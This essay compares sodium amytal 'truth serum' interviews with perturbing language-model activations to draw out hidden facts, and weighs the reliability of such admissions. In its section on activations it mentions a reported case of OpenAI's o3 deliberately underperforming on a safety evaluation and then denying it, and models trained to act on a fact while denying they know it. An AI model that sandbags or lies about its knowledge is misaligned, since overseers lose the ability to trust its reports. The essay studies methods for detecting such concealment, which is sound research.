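# Sodium Amytal Interviews as a Precedent for Perturbing Language Models to Make Them Talk

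## The drug interview, the perturbed model and the measure of reliability

An amytal interview is a conversation with a person whom a doctor has half-sedated with sodium amytal, a barbiturate also known as amobarbital. Psychiatrists called the practice narcoanalysis. Newspapers preferred the term "truth serum", but MacDonald (1955), a Colorado court psychiatrist, pointed out in *Truth Serum* that the drug is not a serum and does not always lead to the truth. From about 1930, doctors gave it to patients who would not or could not speak, and police tried it on suspects. Army psychiatrists began using it in the Second World War. Courts largely refused to admit statements made under the drug. The practice declined from the early 1960s, and the drug itself has nearly disappeared. Brown (2025), in *Sodium Amytal*, describes a woman whose family doctor reported that she was one of only 30 patients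 in the UK with a prescription for it.

Some researchers now do something similar to language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and an experimenter can change those numbers while the model is answering. Several teams have tried this in the hope that a model will reveal something it is withholding. As in the drug interview, the questioner disturbs a subject that may be concealing a fact, hopes it will say more, and then has to decide how much of what it says to believe.

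### How an amytal interview runs

The doctor injects the drug slowly into a vein, because a fast injection can stop the patient's breathing. The dosing guide *Amobarbital*, on Drugs.com, gives a rate of 50 to 100 milligrams a minute. The doctor continues to a total of 200 to 1,000 milligrams, or until the patient grows drowsy, loses attention, slurs words or shows nystagmus, an involuntary flickering of the eyes. At those rates the injection takes two to twenty minutes.

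Barbiturates act on the brain's main inhibitory system, in which the chemical messenger GABA binds to receptors on nerve cells and slows activity in parts of the brain. Alcohol has a similar effect. *"Truth" Drugs in Interrogation*, Bimmerle's 1961 survey of the open literature for the CIA, gives the fullest account of what the questioner then sees. One pharmacologist it cites compares the effect to going through every stage of drunkenness in minutes instead of hours. The face slackens and the body relaxes. A few people briefly become excited or giggly. Most fall asleep and later emerge disoriented and half awake.

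Bimmerle divides the drug's deepening effects into four stages: sedation, unconsciousness with exaggerated reflexes, unconsciousness with no response even to pain, and death. People talk only in the sedative stage, which has three planes. On the first, the drug has little or no visible effect. On the second, the person becomes calm and cloudy, and will later remember nothing from this plane or any deeper one. On the third, speech slurs, old patterns of thought break up, new ones do not form, and the person loses coordination and stops noticing pain. Psychiatrists did their work on this third plane.

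The useful state may last only a few minutes. Interviewers usually made the person unconscious quickly, then asked questions as the person came round, slowly injecting more of the drug to maintain the state. Sheedy (1959), in *Narcointerrogation of a Criminal Suspect*, writes that a person "going under" or "coming out" loses the upper level of control but can still talk. In one set of army hospital interviews that Bimmerle recounts, the useful period lasted five or ten minutes at a time, and the doctors could restart it by putting the patient back to sleep with more amytal. They began with harmless questions about the patient's background, which he had already answered sober, and came to the sensitive matter later, when his speech was thick, mumbling and disconnected.

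People remember little or nothing of the interview afterwards, yet many wake feeling that they revealed a great deal, even when they did not. They therefore cannot say whether a particular answer was a memory, a guess or a sleepy yes to a leading question. Once sober, they can say whether the answer is true, but the questioner used the drug because he did not trust what they said sober.

### Where the idea came from

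The idea of a truth drug is older than the use of amytal as one. In the early twentieth century, doctors gave women in labour morphine and scopolamine, a plant alkaloid, to produce a "twilight sleep". Robert House, an obstetrician in Ferris, Texas, attended one such birth in 1916. According to Distillations' *Stranger Than Fiction* (2015), he asked the husband where the household scales were so that he could weigh the baby, and the apparently unconscious mother answered.

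On 13 February 1922 House tried scopolamine on two prisoners in the Dallas county jail. Accounts of the outcome differ. In Bimmerle's version, the guilt of both men seemed clearly confirmed, but they denied the charges under the drug and juries later found them not guilty. Alvarez-Cruz (2025), in *The US intelligence agencies' search for the "truth serum", 1941-1973*, names the men as W. S. Scrivener and Ed Smith. In this account, Scrivener was a self-confessed thief who denied one further robbery, and Smith was accused of murder and gave drugged testimony that led to his release from a 15-year sentence. House concluded that a person under the drug "cannot create a lie".

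Neither version supports that conclusion. Both men had good reason to deny the crimes, and would have done so even if the drug had no effect on lying. An acquittal or release also does not establish that the prisoner was telling the truth, especially if the drugged statement helped to secure it.

A test in New Orleans two years later had a better design. Newspaper reporters memorised wrong answers to a series of questions and were then interviewed under scopolamine. According to The Psychologist's *Extracting information with drugs*, they failed to keep up the false answers and gave true ones. This was a known-answer test, meaning that the experimenter knew the hidden facts and could score each reply. However, the reporters had nothing at stake, and memory loss could also explain the result. Scopolamine causes amnesia, and a recently learned wrong answer is a much weaker memory than the fact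 it replaces, so a drug that only damaged recent memory would also have led them to give the true answers.

Barbiturates replaced scopolamine as interrogation drugs because scopolamine caused hallucinations, blurred vision and a mouth so dry that talking was hard. Amytal, first made in 1923, became the favourite. Patrick and Howells (1990), in *Barbiturate-assisted interviews in modern clinical practice*, trace amytal's psychiatric use to William Bleckwenn of the University of Wisconsin, who in 1930 was looking for a way to rest psychotic patients so agitated that they risked dying of exhaustion. He kept them asleep for days with repeated injections. He noticed that a few patients became rational for a minute or two just before falling asleep.

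Bleckwenn's results with catatonic patients were far more dramatic. These patients had stopped moving or speaking, and some had lived on feeding tubes for years. *The Chemistry of Truthfulness*, an article in the alumni magazine On Wisconsin, describes how many of them woke after hours of drugged sleep and walked, talked, ate without help, read and wrote. Bleckwenn reported that he could bring such patients to a normal mental level for "from four to eighteen hours a day". One twenty-year-old student, who had stopped talking and eating and then begun to hallucinate, discussed current events, his illness and his plans for the next semester. He relapsed as the drug left his body, but daily injections lengthened the clear periods. Bleckwenn filmed other patients before and after treatment, including a man with his chin on his chest who was buttering bread four hours later.

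When a mute man speaks on film, the film is sufficient proof that he can speak. This kind of result is a performance, and nobody has to take the patient's word for it. What he goes on to say about his past is testimony, which someone has to check against other sources, and the buttered bread is not evidence that it is true.

In 1932, Erich Lindemann extended the drug's use from people who were mute to people who were merely reserved. He gave doses too small for anaesthesia to both "normal and abnormal individuals". Bimmerle quotes his report that the normal ones felt "a general sense of euphoria, ease and confidence" and became markedly more talkative. Patrick and Howells quote him on their willingness "to speak about very personal problems". Lindemann was describing how readily people talked in a friendly experiment, where they faced no penalty for anything they said. His observation is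 therefore only weak evidence about how a suspect trying to avoid prison would respond, and even weaker evidence about whether the talk was true.

### Two expectations about the drug

House stated the theory most plainly in a 1926 deposition. He said that a question travels along the nerve of hearing to the part of the brain where the answer is stored, and the brain sends the answer on to the tongue. Willpower can hold the tongue back and reason can make it lie, but without them "the replies are automatic". *To Make Prisoners Tell the Truth*, a newspaper article from the same year, said that the drugged man can no longer control his answers, "though his memory can reply for him". This effect is generally called disinhibition, a weakening of the restraint that normally keeps someone from saying something.

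The idea makes some sense. A liar has to withhold the true answer, invent another and keep it consistent with everything else he has said, which looks like more work than telling the truth. Barbiturates also seem to impair the most complex mental functions first, and alcohol can weaken restraint before it impairs speech. Sheedy thought barbiturates better suited to the purpose than alcohol because their effects were more predictable and they lowered restraint mainly in speech, whereas alcohol also lowered it in action.

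On House's theory, the replies are true only if memories are stored whole and the drug disables the will without affecting them. Distillations contrasts this with the later finding that people reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, from pieces that different parts of the brain supply, and that the result shifts with mood, belief and repeated questioning. Bimmerle judged that the drugs break up the will to resist, but do so indiscriminately and disturb the wanted information as well. He thought that barbiturates probably depress all nerve cells alike, and that the higher functions suffer most only because they depend on long chains of cells working together. Those functions include recalling where one was on a given night and telling that apart from what one feared or imagined.

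Doctors held this rival expectation almost from the start. In 1923 the Otago Daily Times reported that a New York psychiatrist had called it absurd to try to solve crimes from the babble of a drugged person. If he was right, a half-sedated subject should be prone to confabulation (filling gaps with invented material without intending to deceive) and suggestibility (readily accepting and repeating what the questioner implies). Either can produce a false admission, which is a statement under questioning that confirms something untrue.

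MacDonald doubted the theory for another reason. He argued that restraint is only part of what keeps a suspect quiet, and that fear of conviction also matters. He saw no sign that the drug removed this fear, since suspects under barbiturates could withhold information, keep lying, or confess to crimes they had not committed. He thought suspects were unlikely to reveal anything they were not already prepared to reveal.

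Both expectations are that a drugged person will often say more, but they differ about someone who has nothing to confess. If the drug only removes restraint, that person should keep denying, but if it also damages memory and judgement, he too should begin to admit things.

### Changing a model's activations

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token, it computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it. These lists are the model's activations. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, and repeats the process. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can pause the computation at a given layer, change the list and let the computation continue. Perturbation means any deliberate change of this kind made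 while the model is answering.

Steering is perturbation with a chosen direction. To look for a direction linked to honesty, an experimenter can record the activations while the model processes honest statements, record them again for dishonest ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a list of the same length as the activations. If h stands for the original activations at some layer and h' for the altered ones, steering amounts to

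h' = h + a·v

where the number a sets how hard to push, and a negative a pushes the other way.

Noise injection, which researchers also call fuzzing, has no chosen direction. The formula is

h' = h + e

where e is a list of random numbers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, draw each number in e from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of the curve is the dose. If it is very narrow, the answers hardly change; if it is very wide, the model produces gibberish. The experimenter looks for a width in between, much as the doctor looks for slurred speech short of sleep, and Cywiński and colleagues settled theirs on a separate set of practice prompts before the real test.

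Researchers perturb models in this way because a model's statements about itself may be unreliable. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. To study the problem in a controlled setting, they trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a female user but, when asked directly, replied that it had no information about the user's gender. Such a model must represent the fact somewhere in its activations to act on it, and training has added a habit of denying it. Cywiński and colleagues hypothesized that noise might disrupt this habit and lead the model to reveal the fact, but noise had little effect in their tests.

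Noise is also easier to use than steering, because the experimenter does not need to know what the secret is or which part of the network conceals it. Steering requires somebody to find the right direction first.

Like House's reasoning, this assumes a stored answer, a separate mechanism that blocks it, and an intervention that disables the block without damaging the answer. It is open to the same objection. Adding random numbers disturbs everything the model is computing at that layer, including its grasp of the question. Steering is more selective, but a direction that separates honest text from dishonest text may partly capture what confessions sound like, and a model pushed far enough along it might confess to anything. Still, the theory has a better chance here than it had in Dallas, because the experimenters added the concealment to these test models late. It could therefore be more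 fragile than the knowledge underneath, though experiments would have to establish that.

### What an admission is worth

An increase in admissions is easy to count and easy to mistake for an increase in truth. The likelihood ratio distinguishes the two by measuring how much more often an admission occurs when the admitted thing is true than when it is false.

likelihood ratio = (rate of admission when true) ÷ (rate of admission when false)

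A ratio of 1 means that the admission carries no information, because the guilty and the innocent admit equally often. Multiplying the prior odds of guilt by the ratio gives the odds of guilt after an admission.

An example with invented figures shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the hidden fact has a 20% chance of being true before any questioning. In an ordinary interview, 20% of subjects admit the fact when it is true and 2% when it is false. Perturbation raises these rates to 60% and 20%. In 1,000 interviews of each kind, the fact is true for 200 subjects and false for 800.

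| Invented figures | Ordinary interview | Under perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Admit it when true | 20% | 60% |
| Admit it when false | 2% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 3 |
| True admissions per 1,000 interviews | 40 | 120 |
| False admissions per 1,000 interviews | 16 | 160 |
| Chance that an admission is true | about 71% | about 43% |

The prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. An ordinary admission multiplies them by 10, which gives 2.5, or a chance of about 71%. An admission under perturbation multiplies them by only 3, which gives 0.75, or about 43%. The perturbed interviews yield five times as many admissions, 280 against 56, but each is weaker evidence. An interviewer who looked only at the total would overrate the method, and one who acted on every admission under perturbation would be wrong more often than right.

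The perturbed interview can still be useful. It finds 120 of the 200 true cases, while the ordinary one finds 40. The extra 80 may well be worth the 144 additional false alarms if each lead can easily be checked against evidence that does not depend on the interview (corroboration, in the legal term), but the false alarms are a problem when the admission is the only evidence. Silence also becomes more informative under perturbation. A subject who admits nothing in the ordinary interview still has a 17% chance of hiding the fact, barely below the 20% at the start, compared with about 11% in the perturbed interview.

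House's claim is an extreme case of the same arithmetic. If a drugged person can neither create a lie nor confabulate, the rate of false admissions is zero, the ratio is infinite and a single admission is conclusive. Any damage to memory or judgement raises the rate of false admissions, and even a small rise can lower the ratio sharply. In the example, a perturbation that raises true admissions from 20% to 60% keeps the ratio at 10 or higher only if false admissions are 6% or less. Measuring that rate requires questioning people, or models, that have nothing to admit.

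## Reports from clinics, army hospitals and police work

Doctors and police officers gave the drug to patients and suspects whom they already thought ill, evasive or guilty, and wrote down what followed. They almost never questioned anyone else for comparison. Bimmerle found almost no controlled studies in 1961 and called the psychiatric and police evidence "spotty and anecdotal". Still, the doctors and officers had sat through a great many drug interviews, and several of them were less impressed by the drug than its reputation would suggest.

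### Soldiers reliving combat

In the Second World War, army psychiatrists injected barbiturates into soldiers who had broken down in combat. The aim was abreaction, the release of pent-up emotion. For a few minutes the soldier relived the battle that his doctor believed had caused his symptoms. According to Bimmerle, Roy Grinker and John Spiegel used the method more extensively than any other military psychiatrists. They called it narcosynthesis, and enthusiasm for it outlasted the war. Patrick and Howells quote a writer who declared in 1949 that its future was "infinite and the possibilities endless".

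Grinker and Spiegel themselves came to the more modest conclusion that, with enough time, they could have drawn out essentially the same material and given the patient the same emotional release without drugs in almost every case. Speed is an advantage in a wartime hospital, but it has no bearing on whether the material was accurate. A soldier who tells the same story drugged and sober is drawing on the same memory both times, and often answering the same doctor, so the doctor would need another witness or a record of the action to corroborate the story.

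Lambert and Rees (1944), in *Intravenous Barbiturates in Treatment of Hysteria*, came to a similar conclusion. Doctors then diagnosed hysteria when patients had paralysis, memory loss or other symptoms with no physical disease behind them. According to Patrick and Howells's summary, injected barbiturates gave no significantly better results than hypnosis or general psychiatric treatment, and their only advantage was saving time, particularly with patients who had lost their memory. Lambert and Rees compared treatments, which few of their contemporaries had done, but they looked at which patients got better, and a patient could recover with the help of a false memory.

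Other psychiatrists doubted that the emotional release did much lasting good. One complaint, from 1955, was that doctor and patient could seek a magic cure and neglect the real difficulties.

Weinstein found in a series of studies that amytal did not make his patients more communicative, according to Louis Gottschalk's 1961 review of drugs in interrogation, a chapter in *The Manipulation of Human Behavior*. Before the injection, some patients with brain damage knew where they were and accepted that they were ill. Under the drug, they lost track of where they were, misidentified the examiners and denied being ill. The drug must have damaged these patients' grasp of the facts, because weakened restraint would not turn a true admission into a false denial.

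### Psychological truth and factual truth

Most of the doctors were looking for psychological truth, which Bimmerle distinguishes from the factual truth that a police investigator needs. Psychological truth is whatever is real to the patient at the time, including fantasies and delusions, and an accurate account of those can be crucial to recovery.

Suppose a soldier says under the drug that he let a friend die. He may have done so, or he may only have feared it or blamed himself for surviving. His doctor can treat the guilt in any case, because it is part of what is making him ill, and can judge the treatment by whether he improves. But an investigator who wants to know how the friend died learns very little from the statement, and the soldier's recovery would not show whether it was true.

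Some therapists went further and invented events for patients to relive. The British psychiatrist William Sargant did not think the relived scene had to be real, and he recommended putting the patient back into a past that the therapist had partly made up in order to produce enough excitement. Gottschalk reports that the drugged patient accepts the false version as true and responds with the appropriate emotion. Sargant considered this good technique, but it is alarming for anyone trying to find out what happened, because a patient can show convincing emotion about an event and still be wrong about it.

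*Drug Induced Statements* (Geis and Kamm, 1961) includes a comment from a psychiatrist whose patient had accused her grandfather of incest. Both of her grandfathers had died before she was born. A therapist might have learned something about her fears or her family from the accusation, but it could not have been true of either man. The psychiatrist could be sure of this only because the dates of their deaths did not depend on the patient's account.

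Brickner recorded many interviews with patients under deep barbiturate narcosis and found that the patients broke up words, phrases and ideas and recombined the pieces, often with no logical connection between them. Gottschalk thought that such speech might indirectly reveal something about a patient's life, but that an interrogator should not treat it as fact.

Lawrence Freedman, a psychiatrist known for his work with criminals, gave amytal to men accused of various civil and military offences. All of them were mentally unstable, with conditions ranging from character disorders to psychoses. By Bimmerle's account, the interviews helped the men as patients but seldom gave Freedman a clearer idea of what had happened. He could not tell from an interview whether a given act had taken place. Psychopathic men could go on denying crimes until they lost consciousness, even when every objective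 sign indicated they had committed them. According to the summary at the head of Freedman's article *"Truth" Drugs* (Scientific American, 1960), the drugs do not elicit truth in the sense of objective reality, though they have been useful in psychiatry.

### Feigned incapacity

The drug did better against people who were pretending to be unable to do something. Gagnieur (1949), in *The Judicial Use of Psycho-Narcosis in France*, describes a defendant who was paralyzed on one side and appeared to have aphasia, the loss of the ability to use and understand language. The judge appointed three medical experts, who seem to have suspected that the aphasia was a sham. They questioned him under sodium pentothal, a barbiturate similar to amytal, and he answered distinctly. When he woke, he admitted he had been faking and explained why.

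By answering at all, the defendant proved that he could understand and speak. Gottschalk notes that amytal injections do not relieve aphasia caused by brain injury, so the drug is unlikely to have restored an ability he had really lost.

Speech under the drug counts strongly against damage to the brain's language areas, but it does not distinguish a liar from someone with a psychiatric block. Bleckwenn's catatonic patients also spoke under a barbiturate, and it is hard to believe that they had faked their condition through years on feeding tubes. In the French case, the evidence that the man had been pretending was his own statement. That was only testimony, but he gave it after the drug had worn off, and it damaged his defence.

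Lipton, who reviewed the amytal interview in 1950, found that the drug helped determine whether a foreign subject was only pretending not to understand English. The questioner asks something in English and watches whether the subject responds to its meaning. A response shows that the subject understands English, but a subject who doesn't respond may still be pretending. Bimmerle guessed that the same approach might catch someone hiding a profession by pretending not to understand its jargon.

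Psychiatrists also used patients' performance under the drug for diagnosis. Patrick and Howells describe studies of patients who were confused or appeared to have dementia. Those with a physical brain disease became temporarily worse at mental tasks under amytal, while those with a psychiatric disorder improved. The test could mislead, because amytal also improves thinking in some physical illnesses that resemble psychiatric ones.

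Morris, an army doctor writing in 1945, had to rely much more on what his patients told him. His subjects were soldiers he suspected of faking a disability. They were sullen and unproductive at first under amytal, but later in the interview they tended to admit they were faking and explain why. Morris commonly found a neurosis or psychosis behind the deception. He thought the drug helped detect malingerers, and he may have been right. But the admissions came from drowsy men whose doctor already doubted them. They would be stronger evidence if soldiers with genuine disabilities had kept insisting they were ill under the same questioning.

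MacDonald took nearly the opposite view of suspects who claimed to have forgotten a crime. He thought a person faking amnesia can usually keep it up under the drug, and advised against using it when malingering was the issue. A faker may also pretend to recover his memory because the injection gives him a face-saving excuse, in which case the drug's effect on the brain need not have played any part. Some of Morris's soldiers may have talked for the same reason.

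### Criminal suspects

In one of MacDonald's own cases, police in Denver arrested a 29-year-old man in a stolen car. The boot was bloodstained and smelled of decomposing flesh, and the car's owner had been missing from his home in California for some weeks. The suspect was shot while trying to get away from the police. He claimed to remember nothing between his escape from a Californian mental hospital two months earlier and finding himself wounded in a Denver hospital.

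Under the drug he told a detailed story. He said he had met the car's owner after his escape, and one evening had left the man in the car while he went to buy food. He came back to find the man with his head "bashed in". He had a criminal record and was afraid of being blamed, so he drove to an isolated spot in New Mexico and buried the body. The body later turned up where he had said it was. He eventually confessed to the crime and pleaded insanity, but the jury rejected the plea.

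The story gave the correct location of the grave but falsely cleared the murderer, so it would have been a mistake to believe or dismiss all of it. Nothing in the interview itself showed which part was true. MacDonald still doubted that the drug had served much purpose, because he thought the police would probably have obtained the same information soon without it.

This man appears to be the criminal psychopath in Bimmerle's survey who received 1.5 grams of amytal over five hours. That dose is 50% above the top of the usual range, although he received it over a much longer period. He still feigned amnesia and gave a false account of a murder. MacDonald found him very self-possessed, and the man occasionally asked for more of the drug.

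MacDonald thought the man's amnesia was false partly because he showed no emotion. In another case, strong emotion helped persuade MacDonald that the amnesia was real. A thirty-year-old man had survived knife wounds to his throat and abdomen, and his wife had been found dead with her throat cut. He remembered nothing after an argument with her. Under amytal he recalled that she had stabbed him first and that he had grabbed the knife and attacked her. He then cut his own throat, he recalled, because he was in severe pain and believed he was dying anyway. After the interview he forgot it all again.

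MacDonald based his opinion on the whole psychiatric examination as well as the man's behaviour under the drug. The amnesia may well have been genuine, but the recovered story could still be inaccurate. Sargant's patients showed fitting emotion about events their therapist had invented, and a version in which the wife struck first helped the husband. MacDonald nonetheless saw restoring lost memories as the drug's proper use. He thought it was better at releasing what a person had unconsciously repressed than at extracting what they were consciously hiding, which is what an interrogator usually wants.

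Innocent suspects could also confess. In Hawaii in 1928, a murder suspect under the influence of drugs confessed to writing the ransom note, and investigators later found the real murderer. MacDonald does not name the drug, but it was probably not amytal, since amytal interviews began only around 1930. He also cites a soldier in the army study at Fort Dix who confessed under amytal to a robbery he had taken no part in. MacDonald blamed suggestibility, and warned that confidently asking "You did steal the money, didn't you?" could easily produce a false yes.

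Denials were no more reliable as evidence. In MacDonald's experience, confident criminals looked forward to the test because it let them repeat their stories in a seemingly scientific setting. A credulous jury might then find their denials more convincing, and officers with too much faith in the drug might stop investigating them. MacDonald's *Narcoanalysis and Criminal Law* (1954) advised psychiatrists, on ethical grounds, to refuse requests to perform the procedure as an aid to criminal investigation.

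Some suspects confessed truthfully under the drug. Fred Inbau, a law professor at Northwestern University who had observed or taken part in many such tests, thought these suspects would have told the truth anyway under proper questioning. Someone determined to lie could usually keep lying under the drug.

MacDonald agreed, and suggested why the police might give the drug too much credit. Inbau and John Reid advised interrogators who felt like giving up to continue for another five or ten minutes, because they had often seen resistance break at that point. Some advocates of the drug recommended it as a last resort, so a suspect might receive the injection just as he was about to confess. In the Denver case, the detective captain had thought shortly before the drug interview that the suspect was about to make a statement.

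Inbau's claim that a suspect "would have talked anyway" is also difficult to test, because once the suspect has confessed under the drug, nobody can go back and question him properly without it. The claim is an experienced observer's judgement of what would have happened.

Psychiatrists were divided. Geis and Kamm sent a questionnaire to 350 randomly chosen members of the American Psychiatric Association and received 142 completed replies.

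| Question about narcoanalysis in criminal cases | Answers from the 142 psychiatrists |
|---|---|
| Is it valid for judging whether a person's statements are truthful? | Highly 5%, moderately 46%, invalid and useless 25% |
| Is it valid for detecting feigned amnesia? | Highly 7%, moderately 47%, invalid and useless 25% |
| Can a person resist and control the interview? | Highly possible 11%, quite possible 56%, improbable 20%, impossible 0% |

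The remaining psychiatrists had no opinion or did not answer. About half saw some value in the method, while two-thirds thought that a subject could quite possibly defeat it. Both views can be correct if the drug sometimes produces a useful lead but does not do so reliably. The written comments were more hostile. One psychiatrist who had used amytal for over 25 years wrote that people who wish to talk "will do so with or without drugs", and another had seen several patients lie consistently under deep narcosis. But a third wanted courts to be able to order narcoanalysis in capital cases whether or not the accused agreed. The survey mainly shows that MacDonald and Inbau were not unusual in their doubts. It cannot show who was right, because the respondents relied on the same kind of uncontrolled experience, in one instance only 10 or 12 interviews.

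### From cases to rates and causes

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens. The Denver suspect invented an unknown killer while on amytal, so House's belief that a drugged person "cannot create a lie" does not hold for that drug. The Hawaii confession likewise shows that admissions under drugs are not always true.

Estimating how often these things happen would require counting every interview, including the dull ones, but cases tend to be published because they are striking. MacDonald thought the drug owed its reputation to spectacular newspaper reports rather than careful case histories. False confessions are also especially easy to miss. The one in Hawaii came to light because investigators found the real murderer, but a confession often stops an investigation, in which case a false one would have looked like another success for the drug.

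The cases also don't show that the drug was responsible. A person who talks after the injection has also had a doctor's close attention and has reason to expect that he will talk. MacDonald observed that merely suggesting a truth serum test was occasionally enough to bring on a confession. The psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis suspected in 1941 that the pharmacological effect was "probably trifling in comparison with the suggestive value of the method". To test this, doctors would have to give some patients the same interview with an injection that contained no drug.

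## Placebo-controlled trials of the amytal interview

In *Barbiturate-Facilitated Interviewing* (1979), Dysken, Chang and colleagues tested whether amytal helped doctors recover new and clinically useful information from patients. They interviewed 20 hospital patients who had trouble communicating, once with amytal and once with a saline placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew which injection was which. According to Patrick and Howells, the interviews were moderately useful, but saline worked as well as amytal.

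Without the saline interviews for comparison, a doctor would probably have credited the drug with anything new he learned from the amytal interviews. Saline works as a sham control because the patient still gets an injection, the doctor's attention and the same questions, and still believes he may have had a drug, but receives no barbiturate. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a perturbation in a random direction, of the same size as the one being tested.

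### Mute patients

Thirteen years later, McCall and colleagues (1992) got a very different result in *Controlled investigation of the amobarbital interview for catatonic mutism*. They randomly assigned ten mute catatonic patients to amytal and ten to saline. One doctor ran the infusion over ten minutes, a second conducted a semi-structured interview so that every patient received much the same encouragement, and a third rated how responsive and alert the patient was. None of the three knew whether the patient was getting amytal or saline. This blinding mattered because McCall himself was the interviewer, according to a notice in the journal's *Corrections*.

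Six of the ten patients on amytal responded, and none of the ten on saline did. The doctors then gave each unresponsive patient the other infusion, and four of the ten who had stayed silent on saline responded to amytal. In all, 10 of the 20 patients responded to the drug. The solution held 50 milligrams per millilitre and ran at no more than a millilitre a minute. The response was evident by the fourth minute, when these patients had received at most 200 milligrams, the bottom of the usual range.

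| | Dysken and colleagues | McCall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20 who had trouble communicating | 20 with catatonic mutism |
| Comparison | Every patient had both interviews | Ten began with each infusion; non-responders switched |
| Outcome | New, clinically useful information | Responsiveness and alertness |
| Result with saline | Moderately useful | 0 of 10 responded |
| Result with amytal | No better than saline | 6 of 10 responded |
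| Were statements checked for truth? | No | No |

### What twenty patients can show

If amytal had no effect, the six of McCall's twenty patients who spoke would have spoken that day on either injection. Fisher's exact test gives the chance that random assignment would have put all six in the amytal group. There are 38,760 ways to pick six patients out of twenty, and in 210 of them all six come from the ten on amytal, so the chance is 0.0054, or about 1 in 185. Counting the equally lopsided result in favour of saline doubles this to about 0.011.

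Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but if a single patient had spoken on saline, the p-value would have been 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of the effect is also very uncertain: the observed gap is 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 83. The four patients who switched to amytal add some support, since each had been silent on saline shortly before. But they all received amytal second, after extra time with the doctors.

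A trial of 20 patients, like Dysken's, can also miss a real difference. If a judge had picked the more informative of each patient's two interviews, the judge would have had to pick the amytal interview for at least 15 of the 20 patients to pass the same threshold. If amytal truly gave the better interview in 65% of such patients, a trial of this size would detect the advantage only about a quarter of the time. At 75%, it would do so about 62% of the time. Dysken's finding therefore makes a very large advantage unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

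Blinding is difficult with amytal because it causes slurred speech and flickering eyes, so a doctor sitting beside the patient could often have guessed which injection he had given. A doctor who believed in amytal and guessed correctly would have been inclined to find the amytal interview more useful, so poor blinding does not easily explain why Dysken found no difference. Poor blinding could have biased McCall's trial in the drug's favour, for instance if the interviewer tried harder with patients who looked sedated. However, wishful thinking is less likely to affect a rater's judgement of whether a mute man has spoken, and McCall videotaped the interviews and found that raters agreed closely.

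### Information and speech

The two results are compatible because the trials measured different things. A patient who gave only his name and the date could have counted as a success in McCall's trial but would have given Dysken no new information. The patients also differed. Dysken's had difficulty communicating, but saline interviews still produced information, so amytal had to produce more to show a benefit. McCall's were mute, and saline did not help them.

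Amytal may also have been treating the illness that kept McCall's patients silent. Catatonia responds to several drugs that, like barbiturates, strengthen GABA's inhibitory effect. Rogers, Oldham and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence-based consensus guidelines for the management of catatonia*, describe a brain-imaging study in which patients recovering from catatonia had unusually low binding of a tracer for GABA receptors, including in areas that control movement. A drug that corrects such a fault could restore speech just as it restores walking or eating, even if the patient had not been keeping a secret. A suspect who declines to answer a detective does not have this illness, so McCall's six out of ten does not show how often the drug would make him talk.

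Even in catatonia, half the patients failed to respond. Doses relative to body weight varied more among nonresponders than among responders, which suggests that some nonresponders may have received too little or too much. McCall (1992), in *The addition of intravenous caffeine during an amobarbital interview*, reports that some catatonic patients simply fall asleep during the procedure. He added 500 milligrams of caffeine benzoate in ten interviews to keep patients awake, but had no comparison group.

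Earlier psychiatrists had also believed that speaking under amytal predicted recovery. In *The response to an amobarbital interview as a predictor of therapeutic outcome*, McCall followed 20 mute patients until discharge, and a reviewer who did not know how they had responded to the drug judged their outcomes from their charts. Patients who had stayed silent during the interview improved as often as those who had spoken.

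Neither Dysken nor McCall checked whether what the patients said was true. Information new to the doctors could be something the patient had withheld or something he had just made up, and either might be clinically useful. The trials therefore can't be used to calculate either of the rates that a likelihood ratio requires. Dysken did find that interviewers got no more information with amytal than with salt water, which removes one argument for accepting the drug's risk of error.

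### Other controlled studies

The same split appears in the wider literature. *The amobarbital interview revisited* (Kavirajan, 1999) reviewed papers published in English since 1966 and found that most of the favourable ones were uncontrolled case reports or series. One controlled study of catatonia, presumably McCall's, found amytal clearly better than placebo at getting patients to talk and become alert. Six other controlled studies found no difference. *Safety of Amobarbital* (1997), a psychiatrist's letter to a journal, similarly reports that in placebo-controlled studies intravenous sedatives added very little when doctors took a history from neurotic patients, but beat placebo in catatonia.

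Six null results are more persuasive than one, but they do not rule out a benefit for some patients. The doses varied and the groups were mixed, so a few mute patients could have improved greatly without changing the average much.

A research setting may also suppress the effect researchers want to measure. *The Use of Drugs in Psychiatric Interviews* (1974) reports on a series of controlled drug interviews in which patients showed less emotion than psychiatrists usually described, even when the researchers relaxed the conditions. The researchers suspected that the atmosphere of research had inhibited the patients and perhaps the interviewers. They may be right, but the usual descriptions came from published cases, which favour dramatic interviews.

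Many of these patients nevertheless said they felt better. Improvement was associated with desuppression, the disclosure of something the patient had knowingly kept back. It was unrelated to how much negative emotion they expressed, or to derepression, the return of memories that had been outside awareness. The researchers proposed that a drug may act as a "chemical buffer" against bad feelings, so that the patient can bear to talk about a stressful experience.

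This theory is more modest than House's, in which the drug disables the power to lie. As a buffer, the drug only makes an honest conversation less painful. That would help a patient who wants to talk and finds it hard, but would have much less effect on a suspect who fears conviction. The correlation does not establish even this theory, since patients who were already improving may have found it easier to confide.

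### Lorazepam in place of amytal

Because of safety concerns, doctors have largely replaced barbiturates for catatonia with benzodiazepines, another family of sedatives that act on GABA receptors. They usually choose lorazepam. In the test that Rogers and colleagues describe, a doctor scores the patient's catatonic signs, injects one or two milligrams of lorazepam into a vein and scores the signs again five minutes later. The response counts as positive if the score falls by at least half.

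Reported response rates to benzodiazepines in catatonia are high in Western studies, from 66% to 100%, but range from 0% to 100% in studies from India and elsewhere in Asia. Most of the evidence comes from case series and observational studies. Rogers and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that found no randomised placebo-controlled trials. The Academy of Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry lists one, a 1999 crossover study, but it covered only 17 patients with chronic catatonia. Rogers and colleagues note that mild, long-standing catatonia in schizophrenia tends not to respond to these drugs. For the more common acute form, McCall's small amytal trial is still better controlled than the evidence for the drug that replaced amytal.

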